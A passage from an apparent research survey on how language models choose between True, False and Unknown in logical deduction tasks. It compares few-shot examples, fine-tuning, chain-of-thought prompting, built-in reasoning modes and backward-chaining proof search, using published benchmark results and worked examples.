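The team reports accuracy and response bias, but both error rates can be recovered from these. On completeness problems, accuracy A gives equal weight to decidable and undecidable questions, and counts either definite answer to a decidable question as correct. The bias B runs from 1, if the model always gives a definite answer, to −1, if it always answers that the question is impossible to decide. With R for Unknown recall and F for the false-Unknown rate:

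A = (R + 1 − F) / 2 and B = 1 − R − F

so R = A − B/2 and F = 1 − A − B/2

| Model | Prompt | Bias | Unknown recall | False-Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No examples | 0.20 | 41.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Similar examples | 0.69 | 16.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Different examples | 0.71 | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.16 | 45.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4 | No examples | 0.78 | 19.5% | 2.5% |
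| GPT-4 | Similar examples | 0.65 | 29.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | Different examples | 0.64 | 31.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.56 | 39.6% | 4.4% |
| Llama2-chat | No examples | 0.83 | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama2-chat | Similar examples | 0.86 | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Llama2-chat | Different examples | 0.87 | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| Llama2-chat | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.70 | 14.7% | 15.3% |

GPT-3.5 could barely distinguish decidable from undecidable questions with any prompt. Adding solved examples made it answer "impossible to decide" far less often, by about the same amount on both kinds of question. The paper does not report how many of the five examples were undecidable. If the examples matched the benchmark's mix, about a third were undecidable, and the model gave that answer much less often than that.

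With GPT-4, examples similar to the test problem raised Unknown recall by ten points, but d′ stayed at about 1.1, so the gain looks like a shift in the criterion. With different examples d′ was about 1.25, and with step-by-step reasoning it was about 1.4. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points with similar examples, 5.3 with different ones and 9.1 with reasoning. All three gains exceed the margin of error of nearly ±3 points, but a shift in the criterion can itself raise accuracy. Similar examples were no more useful than different ones.

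The paper's main text reports that examples greatly reduced Llama2-chat's response bias, but this is an average over all the problem types, most of which have no undecidable answer. On the completeness problems, the bias rose slightly.

In a set of easier control problems, the undecidable questions mention a person, object or relation that is absent from the description, like the question about Joey in FOLIO's turkey story. Without any examples, GPT-4 correctly classified 88.6% of these questions as undecidable, compared with 19.5% of the ordinary ones. It could usually apply the label when the missing information was obvious. For such a model, an example that only demonstrates the label would add little, but one that shows how to spot less obvious omissions might help.

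### The share of Unknown examples

Few-shot prompts for ProofWriter and FOLIO differ in how many of the labels their solved examples cover. Fang and colleagues used three examples, one for each label. A third of their examples were therefore Unknown, close to the 34.0% of FOLIO validation items that are Uncertain according to *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026). The baseline prompts in *Prove What You Can* included definitions of the labels and one solved example, which can illustrate only one of the three labels.

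Neither study varied the examples to measure their effect. No published work on either dataset seems to have changed the share, order or content of the Unknown examples and reported both error rates. The evidence comes from related tasks, most with only two labels.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports tests of a base model with 530 billion parameters on HANS, an inference dataset with the labels "entailment" and "non-entailment". The model rarely predicted "non-entailment" when few examples had that label, and predicted it much more often as their share grew. *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning* (2024) found that more positive examples made two smaller base models classify positive film reviews more accurately and negative ones less accurately.

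*Beyond Performance* (2024) found a weaker effect in a much broader test, which used prompts with eight examples on 197 two-label tasks and varied the share of the more common label from 50% to 100%. Performance and bias changed little until that label made up more than 75% of the examples, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than base models. However, averaging over so many tasks could hide large effects on some of them.

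How a model responds to an uneven mix of labels in its examples may also depend on which label it already prefers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used LLaMA-3.1-8B to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. Each prompt contained four solved examples, and the answers to be judged stayed the same. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of one set of 200 answers. The model accepted 55% to 58% of that set when one or two of its examples were acceptances, and 86% when three were.

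That prompt cut wrong rejections to 7, from 30–42 with the other prompts, but raised wrong acceptances to 66, from 33–40. The model's d′ was about 0.8, within the other prompts' range of 0.4 to 0.9, so the examples shifted its criterion without improving its judgement. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance added to this tendency while examples of rejection only offset it. However, only one set of examples had three acceptances, and its mix of question types also differed.

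If the same holds for three-way deduction, extra Unknown examples would most affect models that already overuse the label, and do those models the most harm.

### One example, many examples and their order

The label of a single example can matter a great deal. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested small instruction-tuned models on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The models gave one-word answers without reasoning. For three of them, the table below gives the mismatch between the frequencies of the chosen and correct labels, measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the frequencies to agree.

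| Model | No example | One entailment example | One contradiction example | One neutral example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.0% | 27.8% | 32.0% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 0.7% | Not reported | 29.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 12.2% |

A neutral example distorted the answers most in all three models. Because the three labels were equally common in the dataset, Llama 3.2's mismatch of 60.7% means that one label received about 94% of its answers. The paper does not identify that label. Neutral is the most likely, but the model could also have avoided the label shown in the example. The distortion was much smaller in Gemma 2, the largest model. A fourth model, Mistral 7B, showed no significant difference in performance between the three kinds of example.

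More examples helped some models and not others. With five examples or fewer, Phi-4-mini gave nearly every MNLI item the same answer, but with 15 it did about as well as Gemma 2. Gemma 2's F1 score, which combines precision and recall across the labels, rose by only one point between no examples and 15. Llama 3.1 did best with a single entailment example. Dikaios and colleagues did not vary the order of the examples, but the Megatron-Turing team did and found that mixing the labels worked better than grouping examples by label.

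The particular examples in the prompt can matter more than their number or their labels. In *Beyond Performance*, the best of five example sets for each task gave the base Llama-2 7B an average F1 score of 0.565, and the worst gave it 0.355. Ahmad and colleagues found that accuracy on their video questions varied by 18 points across five choices of a single example, which was more than the average difference between any two of their prompt types. A study that compares one set with an Unknown example to one set without could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the label, so it would need to repeat the comparison with several sets.

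### Examples compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changed the use of Unknown far more than examples in the prompt did, but it also used far more examples. The fine-tuned syllogism models saw one item of each of the 64 forms per pass, for up to 100 passes, or as many as 6,400 syllogisms, compared with five in a prompt. The test used new words but the same forms, so a model could have done well by learning which 37 forms go with "Nothing follows".

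The team tested this partly by replacing one premise with a chain of two or three. After fine-tuning, LLaMA-3 8B's accuracy fell from 99.05% with two premises to 85.36% with four. With same-form examples in the prompt, accuracy fell less, from 53.69% to 49.52%, but was much lower at both lengths. The fine-tuned model's results suggest that it had learned more than the original forms, though it was less accurate on longer problems.

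Fine-tuning also worked well on the undecidable questions in WorldSense. After training on a million generated problems of all types, Llama2 70B reached 97.8% accuracy on the ordinary completeness problems. Its Unknown recall must therefore have been at least 95.6%, and its false-Unknown rate at most 4.4%. With five examples, the chat version had scored about 51%, close to chance. A 7-billion-parameter version reached only 56.2% after 100,000 training problems and 84.3% after a million. The 70B model's training carried over to longer problems of the same kind, but not to questions about parallel and perpendicular streets.

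Fine-tuning can help with much less data. In *Beyond Performance*, training small adapters (extra weights added to a model) on 16 examples considerably improved performance. It also made accuracy more even across labels, but the models' average probabilities for the labels became less balanced.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking on a test with simple syllogisms, where putting the training material in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning on it. But that material was statements from which the model had to draw conclusions, not solved questions. The result shows that models can reason better from facts in the prompt than from facts they were fine-tuned on, but it does not show whether they can learn from examples when to answer Unknown.

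### Newer models

Some newer models reliably recognize when a conclusion doesn't follow, so the base LLaMA-3 8B's failure to copy "Nothing follows" should not be taken as a limitation of current models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) asked 14 newer models whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed. Six models scored above 95% and rejected more than 97% of the invalid syllogisms. Some weaker models had the opposite problem from LLaMA-3 8B and rejected valid syllogisms. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, accepted only 16.2% of the valid ones.

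Adding two valid and two invalid examples to the prompt lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%. The evidence that the examples hurt accuracy is weak, because the drop was significant in one statistical test but another showed no overall difference between the prompts. The best models also had almost no room to improve. The task had no Unknown label, and "incorrect" covered both conclusions that the premises refute and conclusions that they leave open, so the results can't show how examples affect the choice between False and Unknown.

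The tests with an added Unknown option showed that many tuned models now answer Unknown too often, so another Unknown example may not help. An example whose conclusion looks Unknown but can be settled from the premises might be more useful. For instance, it could ask whether Cara, who is unvaccinated, is a nurse. No premise mentions her job, but the rule that all nurses are vaccinated, used in reverse, makes the answer False. Such an example would show the model another check to make before answering Unknown, although none of these studies tested one.

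## Step-by-step reasoning before the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can combine several premises before it chooses a label. This should help on True and False items, because the reasoning can end in a proof. It's less clear that it helps on Unknown items, and it doesn't stop models from overusing that label. In Ling and colleagues' test, models wrote out their reasoning and still labelled about a third of the True and False items Unknown.

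### Proving a verdict and ruling one out

When the answer is True or False, one valid derivation is enough to establish it. Once a model has applied the rule about nurses to Ana, for example, it can ignore the other premises. No single derivation establishes that the answer is Unknown. If a model tries five ways to prove that Ben is vaccinated and they all fail, another way might still work.

To justify Unknown, a model needs two situations that fit all the premises, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. For example, Ben might be a vaccinated doctor in one and an unvaccinated doctor in the other. The first situation rules out the answer False, and the second rules out True. Checking them takes a few lines, but finding them is a different task from deriving consequences, and an instruction to "think step by step" doesn't specify it. In full first-order logic, the task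 can't always be completed, because a systematic search will eventually find any proof that exists, but no procedure can confirm in every case that none exists.

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* describes mReasoner, a program that imitates how people search for such situations. Given "Some artists are bakers" and "Some bakers are chemists", it might represent three people: an artist who is a baker and a chemist, an artist who is a baker, and an artist. Here some artists are chemists, and a hasty reasoner would stop there. A more careful one looks for a counterexample by splitting the first person into an artist who bakes and a chemist who bakes. The premises still hold, but no artist is a chemist, so the reasoner changes its answer to "nothing follows".

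Without that check, a chain of thought can take an invalid step, such as concluding that Ben is unvaccinated because he is not a nurse. It can also stop too early, for instance by answering Unknown for Ana because no premise states outright that she is vaccinated.

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples of such errors from its set of generated deduction problems, which are built from unrelated everyday sentences. The premises of one problem were that either condensation is water vapour turning to liquid or a certain claim about pain is false, and that condensation is not water vapour turning to liquid. Llama3-70B chose the right rule of inference but concluded that the claim about pain was true. Another problem included the premise that some people "mistakenly believe" that most roses grow fairly rapidly. GPT-4o did not infer from this that the belief is false,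 and answered that there was too little information.

The second kind of error becomes more likely as proofs get longer. Suppose that a model finds each step of a proof 95% of the time, independently, and answers Unknown whenever it misses one. Its false-Unknown rate will be 23% on five-step proofs (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% on 20-step proofs. Missing a step does no harm when the correct answer is Unknown, so a weak reasoner can have excellent Unknown recall. Longer reasoning should reduce false Unknowns, but it also gives the model more chances to take an invalid step on items whose correct answer is Unknown.

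### PaLM 2 and "nothing follows"

The PaLM 2 study is the best-known case of models that reasoned step by step and almost never chose the open answer. It tested four sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, none of them instruction-tuned. The team filled each of the 64 syllogism forms with 30 sets of three unrelated occupations, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, to make 1,920 problems.

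The team asked the model for the conclusion that necessarily follows, "or 'nothing follows'" if none does. The prompt listed all nine options in random order and ended with "Let's think this through, step by step". For each problem, the team sampled 30 replies of at most 75 tokens and searched them for the exact wording of an option. They counted the option that appeared most often as the model's answer.

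The team compared the models with 139 people who had answered all 64 forms, with the same nine options, in an earlier experiment. On the 27 forms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time. The two largest models did better, with the best at about 75%. On the 37 forms where nothing follows, the models' accuracy was close to 0%. People also avoid answering that nothing follows, but much less strongly.

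The team therefore based most of its analysis on the 27 valid forms. The claim that larger models reason more accurately than people depends on that choice. A model that scores 75% on the valid forms and 0% on the 37 "nothing follows" forms gets about 32% of all 64 right. People would get about 45% if they average 41% on the "nothing follows" forms.

The scoring may have contributed to the result. A reasoning chain that considers "Some artists are chemists" and then rejects it still contains the phrase, and 75 tokens leave little room to consider several conclusions and reject them all. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models also avoided "nothing follows" under a multiple-choice method with no written reasoning.

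The team wrote one prompt to reduce this reluctance. Near its end, they warned the model that sometimes no conclusion would be valid and told it to output "nothing follows" in those cases. They compared this prompt with the main one only on PaLM 2 XS, the second-smallest model, and reported accuracy only for the 27 valid forms, where the main prompt did slightly better. Those results can't show whether the warning worked, since "nothing follows" is never correct on those forms.

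### Three ways to get an answer from the same model

The team also tried two methods without a chain of thought. In the multiple-choice method, a program scored each of the nine options by how much the prompt raised its probability:

score = log P(option | prompt) − log P(option)

Subtracting the second term keeps a phrase from being chosen just because it is common. The third method gave the model one conclusion at a time to classify as valid or invalid, again scored by probabilities. If none of the eight conclusions had more than a 50% probability of being valid, the program recorded "nothing follows".

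| Method | "Nothing follows" on the 37 forms where it is correct | Accuracy on the 27 valid forms |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Almost never | Highest |
| Multiple choice | Rarely | Lowest |
| Valid or invalid, one conclusion at a time | Often | In between |

Only the third method produced "nothing follows" for a substantial share of the forms. The model never had to write the phrase or choose it over a concrete conclusion, so a reluctance to use it could not affect the result. However, the method gives "nothing follows" only if the model rejects all eight conclusions. If the model wrongly accepted each invalid conclusion 10% of the time, independently, it would reject all eight only 43% of the time.

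Its lower accuracy on the valid forms may be partly due to the model rejecting conclusions too readily. When it rejects the valid conclusion, the program records a false "nothing follows". The gain could therefore come from a stricter threshold for accepting conclusions as well as from better judgement.

These results describe untuned models from 2023. The best models tested by Poddar and colleagues in 2025 judged single conclusions almost perfectly.

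### Direct answers and chain of thought in newer models

*Prove What You Can* compares a prompt that asks only for a label with one that asks for short reasoning first, using five recent models. On average, reasoning raised accuracy from 80.0% to 80.9% on FOLIO and from 83.2% to 87.0% on ProofWriter. On ProverQA, a generated dataset whose hard items need six to nine steps, accuracy went from 65.4% to 65.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from one model:

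| Dataset | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, label only → reasoning | Mean of the other four, label only → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 67.0% → 76.9% | 83.3% → 81.9% |
| ProofWriter | 53.3% → 72.9% | 90.7% → 90.6% |
| ProverQA | 49.0% → 59.0% | 69.5% → 66.5% |

The other four were DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Many recent models reason internally before they reply. If these four did so under both prompts, asking them to reason added little to what they were already doing.

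Overall accuracy doesn't show which labels benefit from chain of thought, and some studies leave out Unknown altogether. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) removes it from ProofWriter and FLD to avoid confusing the method's own failures with real undecidability. That is reasonable for studying proofs, but the results don't show how chain of thought affects accuracy on Unknown.

JustLogic reports results for each label. Chen and colleagues gave older models three solved examples and tested them with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 58.3% to 65.6% for GPT-4o and from 41.8% to 57.8% for Llama3-8B, but lowered it from 54.7% to 51.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The next table shows the results with reasoning for each label, and its last column is derived from the share of all items that each model labelled Uncertain.

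| Model | Accuracy on True | Accuracy on False | Unknown recall | False-Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 83.2% | 95.6% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.5% | 74.9% | 93.7% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 45.1% | 92.9% | 35% |
| Llama3-70B | 54.9% | 40.1% | 96.2% | 35% |
| Llama3-8B | 58.1% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 32.7% | 94.3% | 53% |

Five of the six models had an Unknown recall above 90%, but their false-Unknown rates were between 15% and 53%. Models that reason weakly and answer Unknown when they can't reach a conclusion would produce this pattern. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's errors on determinate items were false Unknowns. Llama3-8B had a low false-Unknown rate because it more often confused True with False instead.

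The high recall means little on this dataset. The statement to judge in a True or False item always appears in the premises, possibly negated, whereas in an Uncertain item it comes from outside the argument. Chen and colleagues found that a simple rule based on this overlap and on negation phrases scores 71.8% without any reasoning. The false-Unknown rates are more informative because the shortcut favors answers other than Unknown on True and False items.

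OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, seems to have cut its reasoning short on the longest problems. It often wrote shorter answers for proofs of five to seven inferences than for proofs of three or four, and it answered Uncertain on 90% of the seven-inference items. That percentage is based on only about ten items, since o1 was tested on just 70.

*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with chain of thought on 203 FOLIO validation items after correcting their labels. The model did worst on False items, getting only 27 of 61 right, compared with 65 of 73 True items and 58 of 69 Uncertain items. These counts don't show whether it labeled the other 34 False items Uncertain or True.

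### Turning a model's reasoning on and off

The clearest evidence about Unknown comes from *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested two models with their built-in reasoning on and off. The benchmark has 2,880 generated problems, split equally among the three labels, with rules that form chains of 5 to 20 steps. Sensitivity (d′) in the table uses the average of the two false-Unknown rates.

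| Model | Built-in reasoning | True items labelled Unknown | False items labelled Unknown | Unknown recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 22.7% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | High effort | 0.6% | 5.7% | 99.0% | 4.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 12.6% | 25.4% | 76.6% | 1.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | 0.6% | 4.5% | 83.2% | 2.91 |

With reasoning on, both models gave far fewer false Unknowns and recognised more of the true ones, which a shift in threshold alone can't produce. The criterion rose from −0.77 to −0.23 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.08 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so both models answered Unknown less readily, but sensitivity rose enough to increase recall anyway.

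The models with reasoning off may still have reasoned before answering. In one printed reply, DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off works through at least ten numbered steps before it answers. The comparison is therefore probably between an ordinary written explanation and the much longer reasoning that the models learned in training. The comparison may also favor DeepSeek, because its reasoning version translated the problems into English and back, and the benchmark kept only those whose labels were unchanged afterward.

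GPT-5.4 without reasoning labelled 87.7% of False items Unknown but only 22.7% of True ones. The benchmark makes a False conclusion by negating a True one, so both need the same chain of rules, and proof length doesn't explain the gap. The difference is that a model can confirm a True conclusion by deriving consequences until it reaches that conclusion. For a False one, it has to detect that its consequences contradict the conclusion, or assume the conclusion and derive a contradiction.

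In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the conclusion is that some animal builds nests, has webbed feet and has no stripes. The premises together make that combination impossible. GPT-5.4 at high effort wrote that the premises didn't establish that such an animal exists, then that they never ruled one out, and answered Unknown. It looked for an explicit denial but didn't try to derive one.

Built-in reasoning doesn't guarantee a low rate of false Unknowns. At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 0.7% of False items Unknown, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 30.0%, and its Unknown recall was only 74.6%. Some errors on Unknown items came from outside knowledge. In one item, the premises included that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion was that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of 2). DeepSeek with reasoning on answered True because it used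 the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd, which wasn't in the premises.

### Asking for both sides or for a counterexample

If models stop after looking only for a proof that the conclusion is true, or only for a proof that it is false, a prompt could tell them to look for both. *Prove What You Can* includes such a prompt. The model first has to state what would make the conclusion true and what would make it false, and break each into smaller goals. It then lists its derivations, with the premises each one uses, before giving a label.

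Naming both goals in the prompt was barely better than ordinary chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.4% on FOLIO and stayed at 65.0% on ProverQA. The models still often derived correct intermediate facts, stopped before they reached the conclusion, and answered Uncertain. When a logic program took over the items they had labelled Uncertain, accuracy on ProverQA rose by 13.8 points. Only about two thirds of ProverQA items are determinate, so the models must have given false Unknowns on at least a fifth of the determinate ones.

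Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, used the same three labels in a task about verb meaning rather than formal deduction. "The carpenter was building a gazebo" doesn't establish whether the carpenter built one, so the answer is Unknown. "The boy was running" entails that the boy ran. They tested a prompt that told the model to look for counterexamples by describing three plausible scenarios in which the event is interrupted before its endpoint, and then to judge.

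Across seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both this prompt and chain of thought reduced unsupported True answers but often made the models reject conclusions that do follow. With chain of thought, this trade-off was large for Llama-3.1-8B. The third prompt in the table explained how the two kinds of verb differ.

| Premise | Correct answer | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, chain of thought | Accuracy, verb types explained |
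|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was building a gazebo | Unknown | 2% | 67% | 36% |
| Was running | True | 98% | 65% | 99% |
| Was running, but it started to hail | True | 85% | 39% | 95% |
| Was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the frame | False | 47% | 15% | 60% |

Across the four equally large groups, chain of thought lowered overall accuracy from 58% to about 47%, while the explanation raised it to about 73%. In the last group, the model with chain of thought answered neither True nor False on 75% of the items, a higher rate than on items where the premises really do leave the answer open. Some of those answers are defensible, because the carpenter might have started again after the storm, but there is no similar defense for the lost accuracy on the running items.

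The wording of the counterexample prompt can lead to this error because it implies that suitable scenarios exist and doesn't tell the model to check whether they make the conclusion false. A boy who stops running because of hail has still run, so the interruption is not a counterexample. In the clinic example, a similar prompt would call for three situations in which Ana is unvaccinated, and a model could produce them only by breaking the rule about nurses.

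It would be safer to ask the model to try to describe one situation in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false, and to check every premise against both. If one of the two were impossible, the model would answer True or False accordingly. Researchers don't seem to have tested this wording on a formal deduction dataset. It could still fail on a long problem, where the model might overlook a premise that one of the situations violates.

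### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

QMFOL's results seem to conflict with those of *AbstentionBench*, which found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%. That benchmark compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell even on questions about mathematics and science.

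The benchmark also tested the models with reasoning limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly. It abstained on unanswerable questions about as often as before on one set of word problems, and less often on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill behaved similarly, while results for o1 were mixed. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, which is the reverse of the withheld answers that Ling and colleagues describe.

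These questions include ones that rest on a false assumption, ask for an opinion, or concern events after the model's training, and most are not Unknown in the logical sense. The closest type leaves out a needed fact, such as a dog's weight when someone asks how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. Such a question still implies that a definite answer exists, and a model trained on solvable problems may fill in a plausible weight. In a three-way task, by contrast, the prompt lists Unknown as a possible answer, and the model only has to judge a given statement.

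A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in *AbstentionBench* with no significant loss of precision. But such instructions are often not enough. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models on mathematical problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems.

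Some failures were invented answers, such as a total that included a delivery charge that was not in the problem. In others, the model kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens, often after identifying the problem as unsolvable. When Liu and colleagues interrupted this reasoning and asked for an answer, the model could correctly answer "I don't know" in more than half of the cases.

Stopping earlier can therefore increase abstention. One method ends the reasoning once the model's intermediate answers agree. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised abstention on unsolvable problems from 21% to 56% and used less than half as many tokens, but it also lowered accuracy on solvable problems from 70% to 63%. Early stopping would probably reduce accuracy more on a deduction task, because an unfinished proof of a True or False item looks the same as an Unknown item.

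## Structured proof search and translation into logic

A model reasoning in free text chooses what to try next and when to stop, and it often stops before finding a proof that exists. In a structured search, a program makes those choices. The model either answers a series of small questions about single facts and rules, or translates the premises into formulas for a logic program to process. In both designs, the answer is Unknown if the search proves neither the conclusion nor its negation.

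### Backward chaining in LAMBADA

Whereas forward chaining starts from the facts, backward chaining starts from the statement to judge, called the goal. It looks for rules that could establish the goal and turns their conditions into new goals. Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, let a program run this search and gave a language model four small jobs, each with its own few-shot prompt:

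- **Fact Check** picks the fact most relevant to the goal and judges whether it proves the goal, disproves it or does neither. If it does neither, the program removes that fact and runs the check once more.
- **Rule Selection** works out what each rule concludes and picks the rules whose conclusion matches the goal, ignoring any "not".
- **Goal Decomposition** turns the conditions of a selected rule into subgoals.
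- **Sign Agreement** judges whether the goal and the rule's conclusion are both positive or both negated, or whether only one of them contains a "not".

The program combines them as follows:

1. Run Fact Check on the goal. If a fact settles it, return Proved or Disproved.
2. If the search has reached its depth limit, return Unknown.
3. Select the matching rules and sort them, shortest first.
4. For each rule, split the goal into subgoals and run the whole procedure on each of them, with the depth limit lowered by one. The rule succeeds only if every subgoal comes back as Proved.
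5. When a rule succeeds, compare the signs. Return Proved if they agree and Disproved if they don't.
6. If no rule succeeds, return Unknown.

A single search covers both verdicts because the sign matters only at the end. The procedure can return Unknown because it has no rules left to try (step 6) or because it has reached the depth limit (step 2). Reaching the depth limit shows only that no proof exists within that limit.

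### Two goals, one search

Here is a short problem in the style of ProofWriter:

- Fact 1: Erin is green.
- Fact 2: Erin is young.
- Fact 3: Harry is green.
- Rule 1: Green, young people are cold.
- Rule 2: Cold people are not kind.
- Rule 3: Rough people are kind.

With a depth limit of two, the search takes the same steps for the goals "Erin is kind" and "Harry is kind" until it checks whether each person is young.

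| Search step | Erin is kind | Harry is kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Check on the goal | No fact settles it | No fact settles it |
| Rules that conclude something about "kind" | Rule 3, then Rule 2 | Rule 3, then Rule 2 |
| Rule 3: is the person rough? | No fact or rule, so Rule 3 fails | No fact or rule, so Rule 3 fails |
| Rule 2: is the person cold? | No fact, but Rule 1 may apply | No fact, but Rule 1 may apply |
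| Rule 1: is the person green? | Yes, by Fact 1 | Yes, by Fact 3 |
| Rule 1: is the person young? | Yes, by Fact 2 | No fact or rule, so Rules 1 and 2 fail |
| Signs of Rule 2 and the goal | "Not kind" and "kind" disagree | Not reached |
| Answer | Disproved | Unknown |

Suppose that Rule Selection overlooks Rule 2. Both searches end in Unknown, which is wrong for Erin but right for Harry. Fact Check could make the opposite error by accepting "Harry is young" based on Fact 2, which is about Erin. The search would then complete a false proof and return Disproved for Harry.

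LAMBADA uses rules in only one direction, as does the forward chaining behind ProofWriter's labels, so it would also return Unknown for "Cara is a nurse" in the clinic example. These answers match ProofWriter's labels but would be false Unknowns on FOLIO, whose labels follow full first-order logic.

### Working forward with Selection-Inference

Kazemi and colleagues compared LAMBADA with Selection-Inference, an earlier method by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins that works forward from the facts. One prompt selects facts and rules that look useful for the goal, and a second derives one new conclusion from them. The program adds this conclusion to the facts and repeats the cycle a fixed number of times. For Erin, the first cycle should produce "Erin is cold" and the second "Erin is not kind". The original method gave only two labels, so for three-way items Kazemi and colleagues passed the derived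 conclusions and the goal to LAMBADA's Fact Check.

Working forward makes it hard to know what to select. To derive "Erin is cold", the model has to pick two facts and a rule that fit together, and a poor first pick can lead to poor later ones. The list also grows with each cycle. On PrOntoQA, another set of generated deduction problems, conclusions later in the sequence were less likely to belong to the correct proof.

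Selection-Inference also wasted steps by repeating conclusions. On ProofWriter items that it labelled Unknown even though a proof exists, only 29% of runs produced five different conclusions, and 7% produced the same conclusion five times. A search that derives "Erin is cold" five times ends without determining whether Erin is kind, and the program can't distinguish this from a search with nothing left to derive. Backward chaining has a more natural stopping point because it ends when no untried rule matches the goal. It also needed far fewer model calls, almost 12 times fewer on the items with the longest proofs.

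### Why missed steps become Unknowns

A structured search misses long proofs for the same reason as a chain of thought. If a proof needs k steps and the search finds each one with probability p, independently of the others, the false-Unknown rate is:

F = 1 − pᵏ

The rate depends strongly on both numbers:

| Chance of finding each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
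| 95% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Here k counts every step in the proof. A rule with two conditions creates two branches that must both succeed, so a proof that is five levels deep can contain many more than five steps.

A lower p does not hurt performance on Unknown items, because they have no proof for the search to miss. The false-Unknown rate therefore measures search quality better than Unknown recall does.

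Spurious steps have the opposite effect. Suppose an Unknown item has m places where one wrongly accepted step would complete a proof, and the model makes this mistake independently at each with probability q. The chance of a false verdict is then 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, or about 10% when q is 1% and m is 10. Harry's case has several such places. For example, wrongly accepting "Harry is young" yields Disproved, while accepting "Harry is rough" yields Proved.

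Trying each step twice reduces false Unknowns. If the two attempts are independent, p rises from 0.95 to 0.9975 and the false-Unknown rate on five-step proofs falls from 23% to about 1%. A second choice also helped LAMBADA's Fact Check, which was 94% accurate when the model could choose one fact and almost 100% accurate when it could choose two. But each extra attempt is another chance to accept a false step, so retrying can add correct True and False verdicts while losing correct Unknowns. Retrying also helps less if the model overlooks the same rule every time.

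### What LAMBADA's mistakes looked like

The experiments used PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. On three-way ProofWriter items with proofs of up to five steps, LAMBADA's accuracy was, in relative terms, 44% higher than chain of thought's and 56% higher than Selection-Inference's.

The confusion matrices fit the pᵏ argument. When LAMBADA answered Proved or Disproved, it was mostly right, slightly more often for Proved. Its notable errors were answering Unknown when a proof or disproof existed. Chain of thought and Selection-Inference showed the same pattern on ProofWriter, with a stronger bias towards Unknown. LAMBADA's advantage thus came at least partly from missing fewer proofs. Rule Selection was the least accurate of LAMBADA's four modules, and overlooking a rule usually leads to a false Unknown.

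On PrOntoQA, Selection-Inference seemed to have a strong tendency to answer Disproved. PrOntoQA has no Unknown items, and Kazemi and colleagues merged Unknown with Disproved when they scored the methods on two labels. This tendency is therefore probably the same failure to find a proof that leads the method to answer Unknown on other datasets.

The team also read 50 chains of thought that reached the right verdict on True and False items, and found a valid proof in only 28% of them, whereas LAMBADA's proofs were mostly valid. Most of the faulty chains of thought used facts or rules that were not in the problem. In this two-label version of ProofWriter, the word "not" in the goal was a strong clue to the answer, so a model could score well without a proof. The three-label version weakens that clue, because Unknown goals occur both with and without "not".

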